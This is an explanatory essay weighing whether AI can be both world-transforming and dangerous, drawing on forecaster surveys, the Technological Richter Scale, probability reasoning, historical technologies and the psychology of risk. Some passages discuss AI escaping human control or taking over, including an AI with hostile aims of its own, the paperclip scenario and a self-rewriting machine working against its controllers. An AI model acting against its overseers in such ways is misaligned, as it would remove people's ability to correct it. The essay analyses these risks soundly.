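# Whether a New Technology Can Be Both World-Transforming and Dangerous, and How to Weigh That Claim About AI

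## What the claim says, and how large a change would count

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming, diagnosing a disease or proving a theorem. Many of the people who build these systems predict that AI will be world-transforming, meaning that it will change how most people live or how most institutions work, for better or worse. Often the same people add that AI could do harm on the same scale. Listeners tend to be suspicious of this combination, because predictions of cures and wealth can seem to contradict predictions of possible catastrophe, and because a forecast about everything can sound like salesmanship. Whether the suspicion is fair depends on what the forecasters claim and how big a change would prove them right.

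### The claim and its denials

An influential version of the claim appeared in 2021 in *The Age of AI*, by Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They argued that AI would change security, economics, political order and knowledge itself. The claim about knowledge is the unusual one. Project Syndicate's reviewer put it as a warning that AI will challenge the primacy that human reason has enjoyed since the Enlightenment. Reviewing the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the US Air Force major Donald Williams Jr. took its premise to be that AI transforms society as no earlier technology has, because older tools changed how people did their tasks, while AI changes how people see themselves. Williams also pointed out that the book's historical comparisons, such as the rise of monotheism in the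 ancient world, never settle whether AI really is unlike earlier revolutionary technologies. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher were fairly calm about the danger because they expected AI to stay under human control.

By 2026 the claim had become larger and more urgent. In July Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the change might be ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, within a few years. He hopes it will bring faster drug discovery, clean energy, new materials and possibly an end to scarcity. He also writes that AI already poses problems for cybersecurity, that nuclear and biological threats may follow soon, and that people will need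 strong safeguards to keep control of systems that improve themselves.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made the double claim at greater length in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it. He is more specific than most about which AI he means. He defines "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that take hours or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He asks the reader to imagine that a country of such geniuses suddenly appeared, and to consider the dangers as a national security adviser would. The country might have hostile aims of its own, terrorists could hire its citizens, or a dictator could use them to seize power. Even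 if it only traded peacefully, it might put everyone else out of work, or destabilise the world by changing it so fast. Amodei thinks the odds of overcoming these risks are good if people act carefully, and expects a far better world afterwards. He also grants that AI may advance more slowly than he imagines, and that some or all of the risks may never materialise.

Amodei's later essays also present AI as both world-transforming and dangerous. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he put AI among the rare technologies that remake the whole field of policy, as nuclear weapons remade geopolitics and the Industrial Revolution remade economic and social questions. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and called for AI companies to slow down because he fears cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption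 and loss of control. Elon Musk's view is starker. According to an opinion column in Financial Express, he thinks that AI can become the world's greatest source of abundance and that humans will lose control of it in about ten years.

In 2026, some business and political leaders bluntly dismissed warnings about AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that much of the industry uses, said there was a "0% chance" that the world would end by 2030 and called such warnings irresponsible, as Hong (2026) reported in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, complained in August of a discourse "filled with doom" in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. President Donald Trump went furthest, posting on September 14 that AI taking over the world or destroying humanity was a "HOAX", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data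 centres*.

### Size, direction and speed

The three denials reject less than they seem to. Within a week of the hoax post, Hong relates, Trump was promising not to stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, or the Internet itself". Shortly before it he had told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated but also that "we can put guardrails", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Zuckerberg, in the same letter that complains of doom, places superintelligence (AI beyond human capacity) among the most important technologies in history, and lists misuse in cybersecurity and biology, government surveillance and the loss of human control as concerns to address. His quarrel with Amodei is mostly about the remedy: he would spread superintelligence as widely as possible so that people and institutions check one another. And Huang called safety concerns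 legitimate. His zero attaches to one outcome by one date, which leaves a great deal of room for AI to be both enormous and dangerous in 2035. (He plainly does not expect that either, but it is a separate claim and would need a separate argument.)

The public debate mixes three questions: how large the change will be (size), whether it will be good or bad (direction), and how soon it will come (speed). Trump agrees with Amodei about size but disagrees about direction. Someone else might agree with Amodei about both but think his timing is wrong by fifty years.

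In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that whether AGI will transform society is "analytically prior" to whether the transformation will help or harm, but that the argument about extinction usually draws attention away from this first question. They divide people by their answer to it. "Transformationalists" believe that continued AI development will profoundly change society, whether they look forward to this or dread it. "Skeptics" doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. This division puts Trump and Zuckerberg in the same group as Amodei and Hassabis. Their opponents on this question include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet.

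Fisher and Severini argue that the camps are divided more by their views of history than by engineering. They say the camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether technical progress tends to speed up, hold steady or level off. Their "strong" transformationalists think the outcome is inevitable, while the "weak" ones think it is likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the weak kind, says it depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible at all, neither of which anyone can guarantee in advance. Fisher and Severini think the strong version would need a great deal of argument to support it, which seems right. But the dispute may be more technical than they suggest. They wrote in January 2025, and by June 2026 Amodei was reporting that AI wrote most of the code at major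 AI companies. That kind of evidence bears on capability, meaning what an AI system can do when tested, and a good deal of older scepticism was about capability. It bears much less on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use by people, firms and governments, where disagreement still depends mostly on views of history.

An AI catastrophe that ended or permanently crippled civilisation would itself be a very large change, so to be consistent, people must give the catastrophe no higher a probability than a very large change. The large change can be more probable, since it might also be a good one. This is why the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* that most respectable arguments for calm are really arguments that the change will be modest. He would like people who expect a modest change to say so, and to add that they would worry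 too if they turned out to be wrong about its size.

The speed of a change is also separate from its size. If the world economy grew by 1% a year for the next 150 years, it would end up about four and a half times as large, though no single year would feel like a revolution. Over that time, people could still have handed every important decision to machines in small steps. Most people who worry about losing control would count that as what they feared.

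### Four ways to measure size

The oldest measure in use comes from economics. In the 1990s Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" for a technology that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that leads its users to invent other things. Electricity is the standard example. Factories, homes and hospitals adopted it, generators and motors improved for decades, and electric motors let factory owners rearrange their factories in ways a central steam engine had not allowed. The test identifies a kind of technology but doesn't measure the size of the change it causes, and a weapon can greatly change the world and still fail the test.

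Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone distinguish three levels of transformative AI. All three require a change that is practically irreversible, but they differ in how far the change reaches. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one domain or sector, such as warfare or education. "Transformative" AI changes most of the important aspects of life and society. "Radically transformative" AI brings a change on the scale of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Other writers use plain "transformative AI" for that highest level. This report does the same, using the term to mean AI that brings about a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution.

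Economic growth looks like the most exact measure. In a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used "explosive growth" to mean growth in world output of more than 30% a year. Output has lately grown by about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years. At 30%, it would double in under three years and multiply nearly fourteenfold in a decade. Annual growth has stayed below 7% since the Second World War.

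The Technological Richter Scale comes from the forecaster Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*, and thezvi quotes its definition at length. As on the earthquake scale, each of the ten levels stands for ten times the effect of the one below, and inventions get rarer as the level rises, with about ten 6s for every 7. Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower. An invention that somebody pays for reaches 4, and the best invention of a year is a 6. Level 7 covers the leading inventions of a decade, and level 8 the candidates for technology of the century, such as cars, electricity and the internet. Level 9 covers the handful of inventions that permanently changed the course of history, among them fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press. A 10 begins a new epoch for the planet, and Silver's example is AI displacing humans from their dominant position on Earth.

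Silver himself placed four familiar technologies on his scale, and the other three columns follow, with some room for argument, from the definitions.

| | General-purpose technology? | Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's ladder | World growth above 30% a year? | Technological Richter Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | Middle rung | No | 8 |
| Credit cards | No, mainly payments | Lowest rung at most | No | Low 7 |
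| Nuclear weapons | No | Lowest rung (war and diplomacy) | No | 9 |
| Social media | Doubtful | Lowest rung, arguably middle | No | High 7 |

Every entry in the growth column is the same, because no technology in history has passed that test. Someone who demands 30% growth before calling AI transformative is therefore asking for something unprecedented. Even a prediction that AI will "only" be as big as electricity is a prediction of one of the largest changes of modern times. A good deal of the argument about AI comes from people judging it by different columns.

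Nuclear weapons have little economic effect and change nothing for most people on most days, but Silver gives them a 9. He admits that they are an odd case, and scores them this high because they were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity. He is scoring them on risk, the chance of a harm together with its size, judged before the outcome is known. That is defensible, but it makes a measure of how large a change is depend partly on whether the change is good or bad. By the same reasoning, AI could earn a 9 for its dangers alone, even if daily life stayed much the same. Silver also puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s. thezvi disagrees and would give it a low 6 at best, and readers in a poll he ran preferred various 6s by a wide margin. He also thinks credit cards might deserve an 8. If people can differ by a whole level, a factor of ten,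 about a technology that has been in wide use for decades, forecasts for AI cannot be much more precise.

The Industrial Revolution is also hard to use as a measure. Between about 1760 and 1840 the world economy grew not quite threefold. By the economist Brad DeLong's estimates, it more than tripled between 1940 and 1965 alone, and it grew roughly thirtyfold over the eighty years to 2020. By growth alone, the computer age has already surpassed the Industrial Revolution, so people who use the Industrial Revolution as a benchmark presumably have more than growth in mind.

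Hassabis gives no unit for his figure, and it fits very different growth rates. If the Industrial Revolution tripled the economy in eighty years, ten times that gain is a 21-fold rise. If the rise takes a tenth of the time, eight years, the economy must grow by about 46% a year, which is well past Davidson's line and faster than the world economy has ever grown. Strictly, though, a change ten times as large at ten times the speed takes as long as the original. A 21-fold rise over eighty years needs less than 4% growth a year, which is slower than the world economy grew between 1940 and 2020. Hassabis surely means something closer to the faster rate, since he expects AGI so soon.

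### What forecasters expect on the Richter scale

The Technological Richter Scale is loose, but it has one great advantage, which is that a large group of informed people has twice been asked to use it. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also polls members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting events. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked them all how likely AI was to reach each level of the scale by 2040.

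On average, experts gave 35% to level 8 ("technology of the century"), 24% to level 9, 11% to level 10, and the remaining 30% to lower levels. Superforecasters gave very similar figures of 34%, 23% and 8.5% for the top three levels, and the public expected less.

The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier, in the summer of 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. In this matched group, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of matched experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer,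 while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level.

The experts' average forecast of about level 8, comparable to electricity, understates the effect they expect, because the scale is logarithmic. If each level means ten times the effect of the one below, the 11% chance of level 10 accounts for about four-fifths of the expected effect, while level 8, the most likely outcome, accounts for under 3%. This arithmetic is rough, since nobody can measure the effect of something like fire, but the small probabilities at the top of the scale still matter more than the average.

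Mowshowitz would dispute how the forecast spreads probability across the levels, rather than its average. When the best models were of the GPT-4 generation, he already thought level 8 was certain without any further big advance. He also finds it hard to imagine a 9 that does not soon become a 10, because an AI able to change the world as much as agriculture did could probably build, or help build, something smarter than people. But the LEAP experts gave level 9 more than twice the probability of level 10. Either they think AI can stall at level 9 for years, or they expect the last step to level 10 to come after 2040.

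The date also matters because it makes the answers depend on speed as well as size. A panelist who was certain that AI would reach level 9, but only in 2060, would have to give a low figure for 2040. Many panelists do expect progress to take a long time. The median expert put an 80% chance on AGI before 2100. AGI here means a commercial system that is better than nine in ten professionals at nearly all desk-bound work and costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. If it comes, the median date was 2050, whereas Hassabis and Amodei speak of a few years.

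The institute asked separately about the direction of the change. Among experts, 57.5% expected AI's effect on the United States over twenty years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42.0% of the public. Yet 68.4% of experts expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 72.7% expected them to become better at solving problems. The direction may therefore differ from one area of life to another.

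Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (November 2025) criticizes another LEAP question. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each description as the best match. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster may expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win the election. Similarly, two panelists may both answer 30% for "slow" when one is nearly certain of that share and the other is barely more confident than not.

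Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that judging an outcome by what a panel will later say is a known technique that lets organisers reward accurate answers where no hard measurement exists. Murphy defended the word "probability", with the qualification that it meant the probability that reality would "best match" a scenario. In December 2025 the institute nonetheless rewrote the passage, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Bouchard was right on this point. The other complaint, that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress and may have pulled answers upward, is harder to settle. Murphy notes that some panelists thought AI had already reached the "slow" scenario.

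The Richter question is better, because the institute asked for the likelihood of each level. But no instrument will measure the level in 2040, so people will have to judge it, and they may well disagree as they do about credit cards. Wording can also change answers greatly. Bouchard points out that in an earlier survey by the same institute, respondents gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When the institute asked for odds of one in some number, with examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. It is probably safest to use the LEAP figures as evidence of how experts rank the outcomes and how their views are changing. Experts think a technology of the century is the most likely result, take the possibility of something much bigger seriously, and thought both more probable in 2026 than in 2025.

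### Prior probability, reference class and likelihood ratio

Three terms from probability theory help describe where people disagree about a figure like 35%. A prior probability is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. People often get one from a reference class, a set of past cases they compare with the new one. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

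Silver's scale supplies a reference class ready-made. By his rule there are about ten 7s for every 8, so imagine 110 important inventions, 100 of them at level 7 and 10 at level 8. Somebody announces a new invention of this class and claims that it is an 8. With nothing else to go on, the prior probability is 10 in 110, or 9%. Now suppose that most large firms adopt the invention within five years, and that this happened with 8 of the ten 8s but only 20 of the hundred 7s. The observation is four times as probable if the claim is true (80% against 20%), so the likelihood ratio is 4. Of the 28 inventions that spread so fast, 8 are 8s, and the probability has risen from 9% to 29%. The same sum in the form that statisticians prefer is

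odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

here 10 to 100, times 4, which gives 40 to 100.

Suppose a second person classes the same invention with general-purpose technologies, and that half of those turn out to be 8s. This person starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and the same evidence raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Both people did the arithmetic correctly and changed their odds by the same factor, but they disagree because they chose different reference classes. Much of the dispute about AI has this form. Holden Karnofsky, for instance, argues that this century already looks so unusual that one more upheaval should surprise people less than they think. The starting probability also depends on how size is measured, because there are several precedents since 1850 for an 8 but none for 30% growth.

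## Whether great benefit and great danger can belong to one technology

A technology can be both beneficial and dangerous in more than one sense. Sometimes it brings benefits and harms together, as cars do when they get people to work but also kill people in crashes. Sometimes it benefits some people and harms others. And sometimes nobody knows whether its effects will be very good or very bad. People who argue about AI often shift between these senses, and an answer that addresses one may not address the others.

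The gains and losses from the mechanical loom fell on different people. Everyone who bought cloth got it cheaper, but many hand weavers lost their living. AI raises the same worry. The premise of CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), an event at a Washington think tank, was that AI would transform the world, and its subject was who would bear the losses. The guest was Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who advises the US president on science and is one of the most outspoken optimists about AI. Three years earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) had argued that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everyone, so prices fall until everyone has it. That is a decent reply to the fear that only the rich will have AI, but it does less to address job losses, since the weavers who lost their living could buy cheap cloth too. Andreessen's reply on jobs is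 that lower prices leave people with money for new things, and that making those things employs the people whom machines replaced. Over decades and across whole economies that has mostly been right, but older weavers needed work sooner than that.

When Amodei and Hassabis speak of cures and catastrophe together, they mostly mean an uncertain future. A surgeon may say that an operation will probably cure the patient and has a 5% chance of killing them. Nobody calls this a contradiction, because the same patient won't be both cured and killed. To see how it works for AI, imagine 100 equally likely futures and two people who sort them into groups. (The numbers are invented.)

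| | Person who doubts that AI will change much | Person who expects AI to change a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| Very good future | 15 | 60 |
| Very bad future | 5 | 20 |
| No great change | 80 | 20 |

No future appears in two rows, so the person on the right can say both that AI will probably turn out very well and that there is a one-in-five chance of disaster. These claims would contradict each other only if their probabilities added up to more than 100%, such as a 90% chance of a very good future and a 30% chance of a very bad one.

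Both people think a large change is three times as likely to be good as bad. They disagree only about how likely a large change is, so the person on the right gives four times the probability to *both* extremes. Someone who becomes convinced that AI is more powerful than they had thought should therefore usually become both more hopeful and more afraid. Raising the probability of the good future means lowering that of the bad one only when the chance of a large change is fixed. Even if a large change would probably be good, the gamble may not be worth taking. If the very bad future is more than three times as bad as the very good one is good, the person on the right expects to lose on average.

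### The argument from power

The table shows only that the two forecasts are consistent. The argument from power gives a reason to expect the same technology to have the potential for both great benefit and great danger, so the combination need not be a suspicious coincidence.

The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, gave a classic version of it. One of his computers had helped to build the American hydrogen bomb, and he was by then a member of the Atomic Energy Commission. He wrote of new techniques that "the more useful they could be, the more unstabilizing their effects can also be". In premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

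1. A technology transforms the world by greatly extending what people can do.
2. People can do harm as well as good, on purpose or by accident.
3. People's control over a power does not automatically grow along with the power.
4. So a technology that brings great benefit tends to bring great danger.

The claim that technologies transform the world by extending human powers fits industrial history well. Von Neumann described the Industrial Revolution as a growing supply of energy, control and communication, each of which made the other two more effective. Because human reaction times and habits stayed much the same, he argued, people used faster machines mostly to do the same things over a larger area rather than to do them sooner, and firms, states and wars all grew. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, the world had room for this growth. By the 1950s it was running out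 of room, which should raise the danger, because an operation that covers the whole earth has nothing outside it to absorb a mistake. AI might differ from earlier machines because systems that act without waiting for people aren't limited by human reaction times, so they could speed events up as well as enlarge them.

Hardly anyone denies that people can do harm with new powers. Andreessen agrees that AI will make things easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. But we can't infer from this how much harm to expect. Most people use most tools decently, and a technology also strengthens those who defend against its misuse. In Aarthi and Sriram's podcast episode *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, Andreessen recommends using AI to build defences in any field where people fear AI weapons. That works if the defenders can keep up. Von Neumann worried that with nuclear weapons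 they could not, because even a minor invention might decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure.

Most of the dispute is about control. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze guests' arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that people who disagree about existential risk differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what, and rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI and an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expects the worst, agree about what AI can do today, and both consider human extinction unacceptable.

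LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI as spam filters block junk mail, and he thinks breakthroughs will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, and that an existential failure would leave no second chance.

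Both arguments seem to claim too much. Countermeasures did follow past breakthroughs, but people had to invent them, often after the damage had shown them what was needed. Seat belts became standard decades after cars did. That record is encouraging about dangers that leave survivors time to learn, but it is little guide to dangers that don't. Yampolskiy sets a standard that no safe technology has ever met. Airliners run on software with bugs, yet flying is very safe because engineers design aircraft so that most faults cannot bring them down. A machine that rewrites itself and works against its controllers would be much harder to make safe than an airliner, but the aim would still be to keep failures small, which is less demanding than preventing them all. The argument's premise requires only that a powerful technology isn't automatically controllable. LeCun's history of threats and countermeasures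 supports that about as well as Yampolskiy's pessimism does.

Von Neumann's forecast is a partial test. He expected the crisis to grow far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, though he thought it presumptuous to say whether it would end in war. No nuclear war followed. *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* reproduces the passage in which he says the only safeguard he could see was a long sequence of small, correct decisions. Something like that seems to have happened, with a good deal of luck during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. So people can keep control of a very dangerous technology for decades, at least when only a few governments have it and making it takes rare materials and enormous plants.

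### Fission, fertiliser and fossil fuels

In 1939 Leo Szilard wrote, and Albert Einstein signed, a letter to President Roosevelt that forecast two uses of uranium, as an important new source of energy and in extremely powerful bombs. Yossi Mekelberg, a professor of international relations, recalls the letter in an Arab News column on AI and comments that the two men were right beyond their wildest fears. Both forecasts had come true within about fifteen years, though a reader in 1939 might have thought they contradicted each other.

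Nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs use the same physical process. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, it releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a reactor, control rods absorb enough of these neutrons that each split leads on average to one more, so the heat stays steady. In a bomb, each split leads to about two more. Eighty doublings take about a millionth of a second and are enough to split roughly a kilogram of uranium. Reactors also produce plutonium, which can be used in bombs, and von Neumann noted that for most of the reactor's first fifteen years, its builders wanted plutonium more than power.

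The benefit proved much smaller than he had hoped when he thought that energy might be as free as air within a few decades. Andreessen blames fear. He says people reasoned that nuclear energy must be bad because nuclear weapons were, and set it aside for fifty years. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, he told Pethokoukis that the losses from such caution are hard to see but just as real as other deaths, citing the millions who die from smoke because they still burn wood indoors. Fear is probably only part of the explanation, since reactors are also expensive to build. But if Andreessen is even partly right, the danger of fission kept people from getting some of its benefit, which means that someone can correctly predict that a technology will bring both benefit and danger and still be badly wrong about how much of each.

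Nitrogen fixation links benefit and harm even more closely. Plants need nitrogen but cannot use it in the form that makes up most of the air. Early in the twentieth century the German chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch worked out how to combine it with hydrogen, using high pressure and a catalyst, to make ammonia on an industrial scale. Farmers now grow much of the world's food with fertiliser made from ammonia. Chemists can also turn ammonia into nitric acid, which is used to make explosives. When the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates in the First World War, this process kept the German army supplied with ammunition. One of its products, ammonium nitrate, is both a common fertiliser and an explosive, so the good and bad uses belong to the same technology. Still, it would be hard to argue that the world would be better off without the process.

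Fossil fuels do much of their harm without any misuse. Coal and oil powered the factories, trains and ships of the modern economy, and burning them releases carbon dioxide that warms the planet. Von Neumann wrote in 1955 that this might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He was less alarmed than a modern reader would be. He took the warming as a sign that people could learn to control the climate deliberately, which he expected within decades, and he worried about climatic warfare. The harm from fossil fuels grows almost in step with the benefit, because the same burning produces both the heat and the carbon dioxide. It also falls largely on people who did not burn the fuel, many of them not yet born.

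### Sanitation, vaccines and asbestos

Sewers, clean water and vaccines count against the argument from power. They changed how nearly everyone lives, above all because most children now survive to adulthood, and they brought very little danger. This is probably because they work by preventing infection, an ability with few other uses. The science behind them is more dangerous, since people have used knowledge of how to grow germs to make both vaccines and biological weapons. Von Neumann thought useful and harmful techniques were usually so closely related that people could never "separate the lions from the lambs" for long.

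So the argument needs a narrower premise. A technology tends to bring great danger if it extends a general power that serves many purposes, including hostile ones, or if its ordinary use has side effects as large as its benefits. Fission and fossil fuels meet that condition, but vaccination doesn't. An AI that could only read X-rays would be more like a vaccine. Intelligence in general seems to be the broadest power there is, and the optimists insist on this as much as anyone. Andreessen credits human intelligence with making the modern world, from medicine to transport, and thinks AI is likely to become the control layer for everything. Anyone who believes this has accepted the hardest part of the argument from power.

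Unlike vaccines, asbestos did great harm without changing how most people live. Builders liked it because it doesn't burn, but its fibres killed a great many people through cancer and lung disease. Danger alone is therefore poor evidence that a technology is world-transforming. Evidence that chatbots harm some of their users is a good reason to fix chatbots, but it doesn't show that AI is bigger than the internet.

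### Which technologies survive

Another explanation of why benefit and danger seem to go together doesn't rely on an argument about power. The psychologists Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that a very beneficial activity may be risky or safe, but an activity with little benefit is unlikely to be very risky, because society would have banned it if it were. Among the remaining activities, benefit and risk should therefore rise together, even though people tend to judge more beneficial activities as less risky.

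A ban can create a correlation between usefulness and danger even when the two are unrelated. Suppose inventors produce 100 technologies: 25 useful and dangerous, 25 useful and safe, 25 useless and dangerous, and 25 useless and safe. Governments then ban the 25 that are useless and dangerous. Half of the useful technologies are dangerous, as before, but none of the remaining useless ones are. The ban has raised the correlation from zero to 0.5 without making any useful technology more dangerous.

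This weakens the historical support for the argument from power. Great technologies may often appear dangerous only because of which technologies governments and customers have already rejected. It does not affect the cases of fission and fossil fuels, where known physics and chemistry link the benefit to the harm regardless of what anyone has banned.

Real screening is also much sloppier than in the example. Cigarettes, one of the items in the psychologists' study, do enormous harm for little benefit and remain legal almost everywhere. Countries took decades to ban asbestos after doctors knew it killed people, and some still allow it. Von Neumann thought bans would fail where they mattered most, because whoever broke a ban on a technique with military uses would gain an advantage. Such a ban would need worldwide enforcement, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if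 the world had already solved its deeper problem.

Future AI systems have not gone through any such screening. In the example, a new invention has a one-in-four chance of being useless and dangerous, and the ban removes all inventions of that kind. The fact that most technologies in daily use are worth their dangers is therefore not evidence that AI will be. We also can't infer from the surviving technologies that AI's dangers will match its promise, because before the ban, useful inventions are no more likely to be dangerous than useless ones. Any reason to expect both great benefit and great danger from AI has to come from how AI works, especially whether it extends a general power faster than people learn to control it.

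Screening also tends to work by trial and error. People used asbestos, fell ill, and eventually stopped using it. If a technology's first serious failure were irreversible, people would learn to ban it too late to prevent the damage.

### Objections

Andreessen argues that the machine pessimists imagine is contradictory, because it is powerful enough to defeat all of humanity but foolish enough to do so for something pointless, such as making paperclips, as in a well-known thought experiment where an AI turns the whole world into them. He thinks a mind that clever would surely see that the goal was stupid. On Aarthi and Sriram's podcast, he adds that language models can already take part in sophisticated moral discussion.

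"Foolish" could mean being bad at getting what one wants, or wanting something that other people consider worthless. Only the first conflicts with being powerful. A swindler who understands what the victim wants and can talk about honesty for hours is better at swindling. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the general claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Some philosophers reply that if there are objective moral truths, a sufficiently rational mind would discover them and act accordingly. It might, but people often know what is right and fail to do it, so the reply holds only if moral knowledge also brings the right motives.

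The objection does weaken one old version of the argument, in which a machine wrecks the world by taking an order too literally, because today's language models usually understand what people mean. These models are also good evidence that great ability and incompetence can coexist without contradiction. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes systems that have beaten people at advanced mathematics and sometimes fail at elementary-school problems. Such a system might be easier to stop because it would make mistakes, or it might be more dangerous to depend on.

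In his essay, Andreessen also objects that AI has no goals. He calls it mathematics and code that people own and control, and thinks it is a category error to expect it to want to kill anyone. But whether people will stay in control is the point in dispute, and a system doesn't need feelings to pursue a goal. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the usual reasons for expecting goal-directed AI, which are that it would be economically valuable and that training may produce it even if nobody intends to. She then looks for flaws in those reasons. By May 2026, when Andreessen and Rogan (2026) discussed the emergence of AI agents in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, companies were selling the ability to pursue goals as a feature. The critic Alan Jacobs, in his marginal notes on the essay, pointed out that Andreessen promises every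 child an infinitely compassionate AI tutor but later insists that AI is only code. If compassion here just means compassionate behaviour, then a machine made of code can behave cruelly too. Even an AI without goals of its own could be dangerous, because terrorists could use it to make a weapon.

Others object that technology is neutral, and that only people make it good or bad. Mekelberg uses this idea to argue that inventors and regulators will determine which way AI goes. But neutrality doesn't rule out danger. Von Neumann also believed that technology was neutral, and he thought this made its danger intrinsic, because a tool that serves any purpose also serves bad ones. Technology isn't entirely neutral, either. Coal warms the planet whether a hospital or an arms factory burns it, and nerve gas has fewer good uses than a vaccine. If AI systems come to choose their own means, their makers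 will have even less reason to call them neutral.

The most serious objection is that technology has generally been good. Andreessen suspects that the benefits far outweigh the harms for most new technologies, perhaps all, and in 2026 he still expected AI's long-term effect to be overwhelmingly positive. People today live longer and are far richer than their ancestors, largely because of technology, so someone who knows only that an invention is new has good reason to start out in favour of it.

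But people know much more than that about AI. "Technology" includes ploughs, spectacles, computer viruses and nerve gas, so the average for the whole category is a poor guide to any one member. People who appeal to the record of past technologies usually leave out weapons, so they already sort technologies by kind and only need to sort further. If AI is a general power, it belongs with fission and fossil fuels more than with spectacles, and that group is small and has a mixed record. Someone can also accept that AI will probably be good, even the best technology ever, and still object to the danger. The person in the right-hand column of the table holds this view, with disaster in twenty of their hundred futures.

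## Why people judge benefit and danger as opposites

Someone who hopes for a great deal from AI and also fears disaster sounds confused to many listeners, although the two expectations are consistent. Psychologists have an explanation. Since the late 1970s, they have asked people to rate long lists of hazards and found that the more beneficial people think something is, the less risky they tend to think it is. People rate vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as high in benefit and low in risk, and smoking and food additives as the reverse. Yet actual benefit and risk should, if anything, rise together, because bans remove things that are both useless and dangerous.

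Finucane and colleagues proposed that people judge risk and benefit by a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. Affect is the good or bad feeling that comes with thinking about something. To work out how risky nuclear power is, a person would have to remember accidents, waste and safety rules, and then weigh them. It is much quicker to notice that nuclear power feels bad and answer that the risk is high. Asked next about benefit, the person relies on the same bad feeling and answers that the benefit is low. Because both answers come from one feeling, benefit and risk look like opposites whatever the facts are.

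This idea leads to two predictions. First, people in a hurry should rely more on feeling, so their ratings of risk and benefit should be more strongly opposed. Second, information about one should change how people judge the other. People told only that a technology is useful should see less risk in it, and people told only that it is dangerous should find it less useful.

### The experiments

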